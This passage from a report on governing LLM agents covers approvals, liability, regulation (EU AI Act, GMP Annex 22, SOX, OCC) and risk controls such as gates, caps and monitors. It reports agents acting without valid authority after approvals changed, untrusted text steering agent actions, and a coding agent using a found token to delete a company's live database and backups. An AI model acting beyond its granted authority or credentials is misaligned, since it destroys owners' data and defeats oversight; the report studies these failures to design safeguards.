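The mark helps the classifier, but the subagent still reads the sentence and may treat it as true. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several open-weight models on 450 tasks with trusted and untrusted versions of the evidence. The models chose different actions for the two versions in only 5.4% of cases where the evidence competed and 1.7% where it was supportive. Labels had some effect, but untrusted text still influenced what the models did. It is safer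 for the payment tool to look up the manager's approval in a record that the model can't write to.

### Approvals that no longer fit the action

An approval can be genuine and still not apply to what the agent does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered the agent's action. In the other five, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

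Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, which checks the approval at the last moment when the system can still hold the action back. The check has to consider each approval as a whole. Suppose a manager approves a $40 refund for one kettle. The customer adds a second kettle to the claim, and the manager approves $80 but then withdraws that approval. If the software asks whether any approval is still valid, the $40 one is. If it asks separately whether any approval matches the current claim, the $80 one does. Both answers are yes, although no valid approval covers the current claim. For approvals *J* and conditions *s*, the software has checked

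∀*s* ∃*J*: *J* meets *s*

when it should have checked

∃*J* ∀*s*: *J* meets *s*

The first formula allows a different approval to meet each condition, while the second requires one approval to meet them all. The service must also check the approval and pay in a single operation, so that the manager can't withdraw the approval in between.

Santos-Grueiro tested what agents do without this check by giving five models tasks with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. In some runs, the approval or one of those conditions then changed. When nobody told the agent, the GPT model went ahead without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet in 30. When the agent received a notice, the GPT model did so in one run and Sonnet in none. With a tool for looking up the current status, the GPT model's count fell to two but Sonnet's only to 22, because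 Sonnet used the tool in just 12 runs. The Qwen and Gemma models acted without authority in 15 and 10 runs, respectively, after receiving a notice.

The commit-time check stopped every unauthorised change in a test that used the same rule as the check. It added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. It can't catch a payment made through another route, or a change in a fact that nobody listed as relevant. A check that is too broad causes needless refusals. For example, a manager may have to approve a refund again after someone corrects a typing error on the ticket.

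Software can also mishandle the approver's answer. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents using three models 300 approvals and 300 refusals. The agents never carried out a refused action, and they left seven of the approved ones unfinished. The software around the models was less reliable. After certain kinds of pause, CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. Deng and colleagues traced these failures to the way CrewAI resumed work, and their repair fixed all of them.

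They also tested 59 public workflows for n8n, a tool in which people draw workflows as diagrams. Four carried out the action after the reviewer chose "Reject", and three of those never checked the answer. The team chose workflows with easily interpreted approval steps, so four in 59 isn't an estimate for n8n as a whole. But people had designed these workflows in advance and anyone could have read them, so having an author and an approval step doesn't guarantee that a refusal stops the action.

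### What the law says so far

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia gave an early ruling on a company's liability for information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about discounts for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply after the flight, but another page on the site ruled this out, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

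The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot reached its answer, and a customer could make the same argument about an agent that wrongly refuses a refund.

Suppliers can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, since they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

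Courts find it easier to judge what a program's owner knew when a person wrote the rules. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had known about the other's mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known, and stressed that the program always gave the same output for the same input. That approach is hard to apply to a script that a model writes at run time.

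The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software explicitly, including software used over the internet. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. They make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. The directive therefore doesn't cover a wrongly refused refund.

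A better test would be a connected kettle whose app uses a model to write heating routines. The owner asks to have hot water ready when they get home, the model writes a routine that keeps heating after the kettle has boiled dry, and the kitchen catches fire.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it and the effect of any ability to learn or gain new features after its release. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. So the kettle company probably couldn't escape liability by pointing out that no person wrote the routine. The owner would still have to prove a defect, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence, such as the app's traces,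 and presume a defect if it doesn't. It is an open question how rare a dangerous routine must be for the app to count as safe.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new danger or changes or increases an existing one. A new heating routine doesn't seem to qualify, because the app is meant to write routines. Someone who adapted the app to run an industrial boiler and sold the result might be liable as a manufacturer.

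Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the cause was software, or a software update, within their control. If the kettle company keeps updating the model behind its app, it will find it hard to use this defence for a fault in the model.

### Whether the deployer should answer for everything

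The strongest reason to hold the deployer, here the shop, responsible is that the customer dealt only with the shop and can't work out which of six parties caused the error. The shop also chose to use an agent, gave it the payment tool and saved money by doing so. It could have blocked the wrong payments without understanding the script. The objection is that the shop can't inspect or retrain the model, and that the model's developer has less reason to fix the fault if the shop always bears the cost.

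The alternative is for each party to answer for what it could have prevented. This puts pressure on whoever can fix the problem, but it also lets each party blame another. The blame can easily end up with the approver, who was the last person involved. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. About 95% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command after 50 or more prompts, so it would be unfair to blame an employee for doing the same under similar conditions.

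The two positions conflict less if the customer's claim is separate from the question of who finally bears the loss. When several companies are liable under the EU directive, an injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves. The same arrangement would suit refunds. The shop would compensate the customer first, then recover the money from a supplier if the supplier was at fault.

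The shop's chance of recovering anything depends on its contracts, and software suppliers commonly limit what they owe to business customers. A deployer should therefore read those terms before giving an agent a payment tool. It should also name an approver with the time to read a plan and the authority to refuse it.

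## Meeting rules that assume a documented process

Many regulations require a company to describe a process, show that it followed the description, and control changes to the process. With Google's refund graph, a shop can give an inspector the graph, last month's tickets, and a list of code changes with the name of whoever approved each one. The inspector can use the list to find which version of the graph applied to each ticket, and that version to see what to look for on the ticket.

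All three demands are harder to meet when a model chooses the steps:

| Demand | Pre-authored workflow | Runtime-composed workflow |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Describe the process | The company can list every step and branch | Before the request, the company can list only tools, instructions and limits |
| Show that the company followed it | An inspector compares some cases with the description | The inspector has no expected path, only rules that every path must satisfy |
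| Control changes | Someone reviews each new version before release | A new sequence of steps can appear with any request |

The third demand depends on whether "the process" means the sequence of steps or the system that chooses them (the model, prompt, tools and limits). An agent may change the sequence with every customer, which is too often for any review board to review each change. The system changes only when one of its parts does, so the second meaning makes compliance possible. The company then has to show that the limits hold for sequences nobody has tried.

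### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses. Its list of these uses includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy, but not refunding a kettle. The main duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Suppose a bank uses an agent for personal loan applications. The agent can ask for payslips, query a credit bureau and pass figures to a scoring program, in any order. Article 11 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's general logic, its architecture, its test results and the measures for human oversight, but doesn't require a list of steps for each case. The provider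 could describe the tools, the conditions for using each one, and the range of applications it tested. For a stepwise agent, though, the "general logic" amounts to a model in a loop. Readers can learn very little from that about which checks an applicant will face, so they have to get most of the information from the tests and limits.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The Act lists the events to record for only one kind of biometric system. A log of final credit scores would be of little use if the agent had skipped the credit bureau, so a bank would also need to record the tool calls and their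 results.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and the provider's design must account for people's tendency to trust machines too much. A stop button meets part of this requirement. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so a bank that relied on someone clicking "approve" all day would struggle to show that the oversight worked.

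The Act's rules on changes suit agents better. A change is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A new order of steps is probably not a modification at all if the agent keeps to the documented tools and limits, because the provider assessed a system that chooses its own order. If the bank added a tool that reads applicants' social media, the original assessment would no longer cover what the agent does. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties.

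Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation. Most agents built on commercial models don't learn in this way, so their providers would have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition of a substantial modification. A statement that the provider will switch to newer models as they appear is probably too vague to count as a plan, but a commitment to switch if the new model passes specified tests has a better chance.

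No authority has had to decide any of this under the high-risk rules, because those duties haven't started. Even after they start, there may be few decisions to learn from, because providers of credit systems assess their own compliance and don't need a regulator's approval before release.

### Medicine manufacture

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules for making medicines of consistent quality. Annex 11 of the EU's GMP guide covers computerised systems. Its 2011 version calls for manufacturers to validate their systems, which means showing with documented tests that they suit their purpose. It also calls for them to keep an up-to-date description of each critical system, including its data flows, and to change a system only under a defined procedure. For makers of veterinary medicines, requirements that the guidance expressed as "should" have been directly applicable law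 since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*. The law includes an annex on computerised systems.

The EU proposed a separate annex for AI in 2025, together with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspection authorities. PIC/S's *Annex 22* sets conditions for models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data:

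| Kind of model | Example | Critical use under the draft |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Static and deterministic | An image classifier, frozen after training, that always gives the same verdict on the same picture of a tablet | Allowed after testing |
| Dynamic | A classifier that keeps learning from each batch | Should not be used |
| Probabilistic | A frozen model that may give different answers to the same input | Should not be used |
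| Generative, including language models | An agent that decides which tests a batch needs | Should not be used |

A language model can be static, since its parameters normally stay fixed between versions. The draft excludes it mainly because its outputs vary. But determinism is a poor substitute for reliability, because a deterministic model can repeat the same error on every batch. Determinism does give inspectors a test they can repeat, which is valuable but doesn't justify banning language models from every critical use.

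The rest of the draft shows what a manufacturer would have to submit if regulators lifted the exclusion. An expert in the process would describe the intended use and all common and rare variations in the inputs. The manufacturer would set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, and have a test plan approved before running any tests. The test data would have to be data the developers had not seen. After release, any change to the model, the system or the process would require a new test or a written justification for skipping one.

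An agent could meet most of these conditions, because they concern results. The hard part is describing the inputs. A camera that inspects tablets has to detect chips, cracks and stains, but an agent that investigates why a batch failed may encounter anything from a mislabelled drum to a broken air conditioner. Companies want an agent for such investigations because they can't list the possibilities in advance.

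The draft currently allows language models only in non-critical work, where qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable. For example, a model could summarise training records, and the manufacturer would document who checks the summaries.

This exclusion may change. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative models, and the agency held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. GMP Publishing reports that many respondents opposed banning particular technologies outright and preferred an approach based on how critical the use is and what controls surround it. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* described EMA as reassessing the exclusion. But Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still called the annex a draft on 17 November,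 so regulators have not accepted agents in critical steps. The result also matters outside Europe, because manufacturers that export to the EU are expected to meet its GMP rules wherever they operate (PharmTech, 2026).

Record retention would also be a problem for any agent used in a critical step. Manufacturers must keep batch records for at least five years after a qualified person certifies the batch, or one year after the batch expires, whichever is longer. The provider may well have retired the agent's model before that period ends. An inspector could then read what the agent did but couldn't run it again, so the trace would have to contain everything needed to judge the agent's decision.

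### Financial reporting in the United States

Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the management of a company listed in the United States must assess each year whether it can rely on the company's internal controls to prevent or detect material errors in its accounts. Larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on this. Refunds are relevant because they reduce revenue. A fault that affects every claim might mislead investors, though one wrong payment of $40 won't.

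The auditor works under AS 2201, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). An auditor often starts by following a transaction from its origin to the financial records, then tests whether each important control is well designed and whether it operated. Asking staff isn't enough to show that a control operated, so the auditor also inspects documents, watches the work or repeats the control to see whether the result is the same.

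AS 2201 allows a shortcut called benchmarking for fully automated controls, because unchanged code isn't subject to human lapses such as fatigue or forgetting a step. Once an auditor has tested such a control, later audits don't need to repeat the specific tests if the control hasn't changed and the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations remain effective. Benchmarking is most suitable when the auditor can match the control to a defined program, the application rarely changes, and there are reliable records of when each program went into production.

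A stepwise agent fits this badly because its path isn't a defined program, and a correct result on Monday doesn't establish what it will do on Tuesday. The auditor would have to sample its work, more as they would a person's. A random sample of 25 tickets with no errors rules out only error rates above about 11%, with 95% confidence. That may be enough for one control among several, but it is weak evidence if the agent's own behaviour is the only safeguard.

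The company can instead put the control in a separate, ordinary program. A monitor in front of the payment tool could refuse any refund without a finding of eligibility, and any refund above $200 without a manager's approval. The auditor could read the monitor's code, test it with a forbidden refund and confirm that nobody had changed it during the year. The control would then work the same way whatever route the agent took to the payment tool.

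The monitor can't check whether a finding of eligibility was right, so the auditor still needs to judge a sample of claims independently. It also can't detect refunds that the company owes but the agent never requested, which are debts missing from the accounts. To find these refunds, the company has to compare eligible claims with payments, perhaps monthly.

Generated scripts are harder to reconcile with change management, which normally requires someone other than the author to test and approve a program change before it reaches the live system. If a model writes a script and the runtime executes it straight away, nobody else checks it first. A company could argue that the runtime is the program and each script is data, like an entry in a spreadsheet. That argument is reasonable when the script can only arrange a few approved steps, but much less convincing when the script is a JavaScript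 program whose subagents can change the ledger. AS 2201 doesn't settle when a script counts as a program change.

The company needs more evidence of each run than the agent's own log. Linked records like those on Hong's platform would help. In one live run, which read an inventory of computers, he traced the task from submission to the final receipt and confirmed that the local and central copies of the result matched. He also points out that a configuration file shows only which model the company requested, so the company needs a record of the actual call to establish which one ran. But that run only read data, so it doesn't show that the records would satisfy an auditor of real payments.

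Neither the PCAOB nor the Securities and Exchange Commission approves a company's controls in advance. Each auditor decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and the working papers are not public. Some auditors may already have accepted agents surrounded by fixed controls, but other companies have no general ruling to cite.

### US banks

For fifteen years, the main US guidance on models in banking was SR 11-7, issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its main assumptions. It also called on banks to examine whether a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its outputs with what actually happened. That comparison is hard to make for an agent, because its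 output may be a series of actions rather than a number. A bank can compare a forecast of loan losses with the actual losses, but it has no obvious benchmark for an agent's sequence of steps.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, sets out the scope of the new guidance, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also adopted. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", along with deterministic, rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A loan process written in ordinary `if` statements and an agent that picks its own steps can therefore both fall outside the guidance, but a credit-scoring model that either of them calls is covered. The guidance isn't enforceable, and banks won't face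 supervisory criticism for departing from it.

The gap didn't last long for national banks. On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners under the title *Super Intelligence* (2026), the US government's new term for AI. The framework, OCC (2026), is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. It suggests basing the level of control on what could go wrong and how much authority the system has. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

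The framework comes close to specifying what a bank could document instead of a list of steps. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is and isn't designed to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may access, the actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. It may do this before deployment and again after a material change. A bank can write all of this without knowing the order of the steps in any particular run.

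Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says of change control that one validation before release may not be enough when outputs vary or a supplier updates the model. It adds that giving an agent access to more customer data, or permission to make payments, can change its risk even if the model stays the same. A bank should therefore treat a new permission as a change that needs review. For changes made by suppliers, National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests contract terms that cover material changes, incident notification and audit rights.

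National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* advises banks to state an agent's boundaries in testable terms and to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important actions, including tool calls, approvals and overrides. For example, a bank can test the rule "The agent never releases a fraud hold above $1,000 without approval from an authorised employee", but not "The agent acts responsibly". The bank can also work out from the first rule which records it needs.

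Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that US regulators were already asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they monitor and approve actions, and whether they can track and audit agents' decisions. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions and risk tiers.

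The OCC's framework shows that a US regulator is prepared to examine agents through their purpose, permissions and records, without first requiring a fixed sequence of steps. This does not amount to approval. The framework creates no requirements, so a bank can't claim to comply with it, and the results of bank examinations are generally confidential.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

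A regulator can approve changes before they happen, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for some medical devices. A manufacturer may need new clearance from the FDA when it significantly changes a device. For software that improves through retraining, this could mean a new application for each important update. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and can later make the changes described there without a new application, if it follows the plan.

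The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect each other.

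Suppose software marks possible fractures on X-rays, and the FDA has cleared it with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it finds 90 of every 100 fractures. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan requires the new version to reach a sensitivity of at least 90%, with no increase in false alarms, when tested on images not used in training. The manufacturer can release the new version if it reaches 92% without more false alarms, but the old version stays in use if the new one reaches only 88%. A version that detects tumours is outside the plan, however well it performs, because it would change the device's purpose.

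The FDA thus approves a set of future versions without seeing any of them. A regulator could do the same for parts of a runtime-composed system, though not equally well for all:

| Change to the loan agent | Could a plan of this kind cover it? |
| :- | :- |
| A new version of the model | Yes, if it passes a stated set of tests before the bank switches |
| A rewritten prompt | Yes, with the same tests |
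| Access to another credit bureau | Probably, if the plan names the type of data and how to test its use |
| Permission to pay out loans | No, since this gives the agent a new kind of power |
| A new sequence of existing tools for one applicant | Only if software can check the sequence automatically |

The first two rows are close to the FDA's case, provided that the tests are large enough to reveal a small drop in success.

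The X-ray manufacturer tests one version on many images and then uses it on many patients. In the last row, an agent may compose a plan for one applicant and never use it again, so the company cannot measure how often that plan fails. The regulator would have to approve the rules, the software that enforces them, and test results from a large sample of the plans that the system tends to write. The company could then show that each new plan passed the check, but not that it served the applicant well.

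A precedent from the pharmaceutical industry is closer in one respect, because regulators there already accept processes that vary from run to run. Under ICH Q8, an international guideline on drug development, a manufacturer can propose a *design space*, a range of conditions within which it has shown that the product keeps its quality. Once a regulator approves the range, moving within it doesn't count as a change, so one batch may be dried at a higher temperature for less time than the next without fresh approval.

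A design space works because small differences in temperature usually have small, predictable effects, so experiments at a few points support conclusions about the points between them. But a one-step difference between plans can have a large effect. If a refund plan omits only the policy check, it pays people who don't qualify. Testing a thousand plans is therefore weaker evidence about the next plan than testing a few temperatures is about those in between. A small planning language with a reliable checker reduces this problem because the checker examines each new plan directly instead of relying on its resemblance to old ones.

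### Whether to keep such systems out of regulated steps

One approach, taken in the draft of Annex 22, is to use language models around the critical steps but not in them. This keeps the inspector's job manageable, and in many cases companies lose little by it. A bank, for example, doesn't need an agent to apply a fixed lending formula. Companies can also have a model write a workflow once, then validate and freeze it like other software.

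A documented process also protects people from unequal treatment that may not show up in the results. Two applicants with the same finances may both get loans, but the agent may ask one for two payslips and the other for three years of tax returns. A test of the final decisions would not detect this difference. With a fixed process, the bank can show that both applicants faced the same requirements.

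The practitioners Vu and colleagues interviewed preferred partial limits to a ban. They suggested giving agents freedom in low-risk work such as preparing data, restricting that freedom for system changes and outside communications, and widening it as trust grows. They also expected agents to improve compliance by monitoring rules and enforcing standards, though none of the practitioners had used an agent yet.

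The opposing view is that rules should set limits and require results to be tested, whatever technology produces them. The best argument for it is that regulators already let people use judgement. An experienced investigator at a medicine factory doesn't give identical outputs for identical inputs, and no one has a complete description of how she thinks. The factory trains her, limits her authority, records her work and checks her performance. The draft of Annex 22 itself calls for monitoring a model's human operator "like any other manual process". It seems inconsistent to accept variation from a person under those controls but reject it from a model under any controls.

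The comparison is limited because ten investigators at a factory make somewhat different mistakes and may notice each other's, while ten thousand runs of one model can all share the same fault.

Testing the results also works only when failures are common enough to measure and show up in time. A shop learns about wrongly refused refunds within days because customers complain. A manufacturer would need about 300,000 clean runs to claim with 95% confidence that a fault contaminates no more than one batch in 100,000, and patients might fall ill before anyone noticed the first failure. It makes sense to allow agents in regulated steps where errors are visible, limited in size and reversible, and to require a fixed process where errors are rare, hidden or permanent. The OCC's emphasis on consequences allows for this distinction, unlike a ban on a type of model.

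An agent can still influence a regulated step that it doesn't carry out. Suppose a fixed formula approves the loan and the agent only collects the documents. If the agent finds three payslips and passes on only the two with overtime, the formula will work as documented and approve a loan that the applicant can't afford. The company therefore has to control the inputs to the fixed step as well as the step itself, for example by requiring all payslips from a stated period and rejecting the application if one is missing.

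## Deciding how much risk to accept in operation

Before a company puts a refund process into service, it needs some idea of what the mistakes will cost. Engineers often use *failure mode and effects analysis* for this. They list the ways each step can fail, then estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. In a simple version, the expected loss over *n* tickets is

*n*(*p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …)

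where each *p* is the chance of one kind of failure on a ticket and each *h* is its cost. With invented figures, the list for Google's refund graph might look like this:

| Failure | Chance per ticket | Cost | Expected loss per 1,000 tickets |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The purchase history doesn't load | 1% | $2 | $20 |
| The policy check accepts a claim that doesn't qualify | 2% | $40 | $800 |
| The policy check refuses a claim that does qualify | 1% | $60 | $600 |
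| The email doesn't arrive | 0.5% | $5 | $25 |

The total is $1,445. Any of these estimates could be wrong, but the company can see that the policy check causes nearly all of the loss. It can also be fairly confident that the list covers the main failures, because the graph has only five operations and two paths.

The refund agent can fail in the same four ways. It can also pay before checking the policy, or tell a customer to throw away a kettle that turns out not to qualify. Someone can list these failures after thinking of them or seeing them happen, but the agent may fail in a new way the next day. If it can write its own commands, as the terminal agents on ServiceNow could, no list of its possible failures can be complete.

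Testing doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how often an agent fails and not how bad a failure can get. About 300 runs without a failure suggest that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. That is reassuring if each failure costs $40, but a single failure that erases the customer records could cost more than all the others together. Records of past incidents can help a company extend its list. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), for example, sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure. But these records can't show how likely an incident is, because nobody knows how many runs went well.

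### Limiting what the agent can reach

A company can limit the harm that any plan could cause without predicting what the agent will do. Suppose the payment tool blocks refunds above $200 and stops paying after $2,000 in one day. The agent might pay the same customer twice, pay strangers, or lose money in a way nobody has imagined, but it can't pay out more than $2,000 that day. The company can work out this limit from a list of the agent's permissions, which it can write before the run, without listing the steps the agent might take.

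*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* supports this approach. Every kind of failure it collected occurred at both levels of autonomy it compared. When an agent failed, what users could see, stop and undo depended on how someone had set up the agent as well as on the model.

A limit on payments doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as a false promise in an email. It also works only if the company knows everything the agent can reach, and companies can be wrong about that.

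### How PocketOS lost its data

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the programming assistant Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the database and the backups on the same storage volume with a single request to Railway, the hosting company. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

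According to the AI Incident Database, the agent had been working on a task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the agent found a long-lived access token (a password for programs) on disk and used it to send the request. Crane says the token was for routine work on web domains, but it could also delete live data. Customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on Railway's website, but the interface for other programs deleted data at once. Railway has since recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

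Railway's software checked the request in isolation and found it valid under its rules. A person who looked at the whole run would have seen a task about a test system, a token from somewhere else and an attempt to delete live data. But a rule that a person must confirm any deletion of live data would have stopped the request, even if the software enforcing it had no information about the earlier steps. The rule would have had to cover every route to the data, since the safeguards on Railway's website didn't apply to requests that bypassed it.

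### Credentials, caps and separate systems

A narrower token would also have prevented the loss. On Hong's platform, an agent on a customer's computer starts in read-only mode with no permitted tools, and its authority to act is tied to a particular task. The platform checks some direct commands before they run, but on another route, a monitor can only flag actions the agent has already taken.

Narrow credentials take staff time to set up, because someone has to decide what each task needs. They also make an agent less adaptable. The agent has to search beyond the account named on the ticket to find the kettle that a customer bought under another email address. If its credentials cover only that account, it will get stuck just as the fixed workflow did. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read more records than it can change, although an agent that can read every customer's record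 can also reveal one to the wrong person.

Separating test systems from live ones also limits the damage. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, lost his live site and its database while using Claude Code to update a different website. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a set-up mistake on a new laptop, which meant the automation could not tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says his first mistake was putting the two projects on shared infrastructure to save money. Full separation requires paying for two sets of everything and keeping the test copy similar enough to the live system to be useful. It also fails if a token for the live system is stored in the test one, as happened at PocketOS.

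In Claude Code, the cap on simultaneous subagents mainly gives a person time to notice a problem and stop the run. The default cap is 16, and users can change it to any number from 1 to 256. If each subagent takes two minutes, a run with 16 at a time reaches the limit of 1,000 subagents per run in just over two hours, while a run with 256 at a time reaches it in about eight minutes.

The runtime also rejects any list of more than 4,096 items in a single call. Anthropic's documentation explains that if the runtime processed the first 4,096 and dropped the rest, the script wouldn't detect that part of the work was missing. Other limits are only advisory. A run that schedules more than 25 subagents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens triggers a warning but continues. Claude also receives a guideline on how many subagents to use, by default fewer than ten on most plans, which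 the user's request can override.

These caps apply to one run, so a chain of three runs could start 3,000 subagents. They don't limit how many tokens a subagent uses, how many tool calls it makes or how much money it spends. PocketOS lost its database to a single request from one agent, which a cap on subagents would not have prevented. Such a cap protects the user's computer and roughly limits the bill. The deployer needs other limits for payments and deletions, preferably in the tools that carry them out.

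Those limits also slow legitimate work. In the kettle recall, 130 refunds of $40 come to $5,200. With a daily cap of $2,000, the shop can refund 50 customers on each of the first two days and the last 30 on the third. A manager could raise the cap for the recall, but should have to do so personally, because the cap wouldn't restrict an agent that could raise it.

### Whether a gate is worth its cost

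A *gate* holds an action until someone or something approves it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: a person approves each important action beforehand, a person reviews the results afterwards, or the agent works alone until a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask. Reviewing afterwards suits a draft document but is too late for an irreversible action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends placing gates according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

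All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the kettle shop's agent decides what happens to pallets of returned stock. Each month it sends 200 pallets to be crushed, and one of them, on average, holds $2,000 worth of kettles that the shop could have repaired and sold. With a gate, an employee spends two minutes on each pallet, at a cost of $1, and catches three out of four wrong decisions. (Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did about this well with the best version of their prompt.) Waiting for the employee costs another $3 per pallet in warehouse space.

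| Expected cost per month | Without a gate | With a gate |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Good stock crushed | $2,000 | $500 |
| Employee's time | $0 | $200 |
| Delays | $0 | $600 |
| Total | $2,000 | $1,300 |

The gate saves $700 a month, but if each delay cost $7 instead of $3, the total with the gate would be $2,100 and the shop would be better off without it. In general, a gate pays for itself when

*p*(1 − *m*)*H* > *r* + *d*

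where *p* is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, *m* is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer misses, *H* is the harm from a wrong decision, *r* is the cost of a review and *d* is the cost of the delay. With the shop's figures, the left side is $7.50 and the right side is $4. The gate stops paying for itself if the agent improves to fewer than one mistake in 375 decisions. The formula leaves out good decisions that the reviewer wrongly refuses, which would make the gate somewhat less attractive.

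Average losses are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose that each of the 200 monthly actions has a one in 200,000 chance of causing $2 million of damage. The expected loss is $2,000 a month, the same as for the pallets. But a small company could absorb the loss of a pallet every month and might not survive a single $2 million loss. It also couldn't confirm the probability, because that would take about 600,000 clean runs, or 250 years at this rate. For such actions, it makes more sense to limit the possible harm than to rely on the average.

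Sometimes a company can avoid the choice by making the action reversible for a while. Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't require anyone to approve ordinary deletions, and the shop could leave pallets in a holding area for two days before crushing them. The delay takes up storage space and helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. It also doesn't suit every deletion, since a customer may have good reason to want personal data erased immediately.

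### When each step looks acceptable

A gate works well when a single recognisable action causes the harm. OpenAI found that this isn't always how harm occurs with models that work for hours or days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes what happened when a small number of the company's employees used such a model internally.

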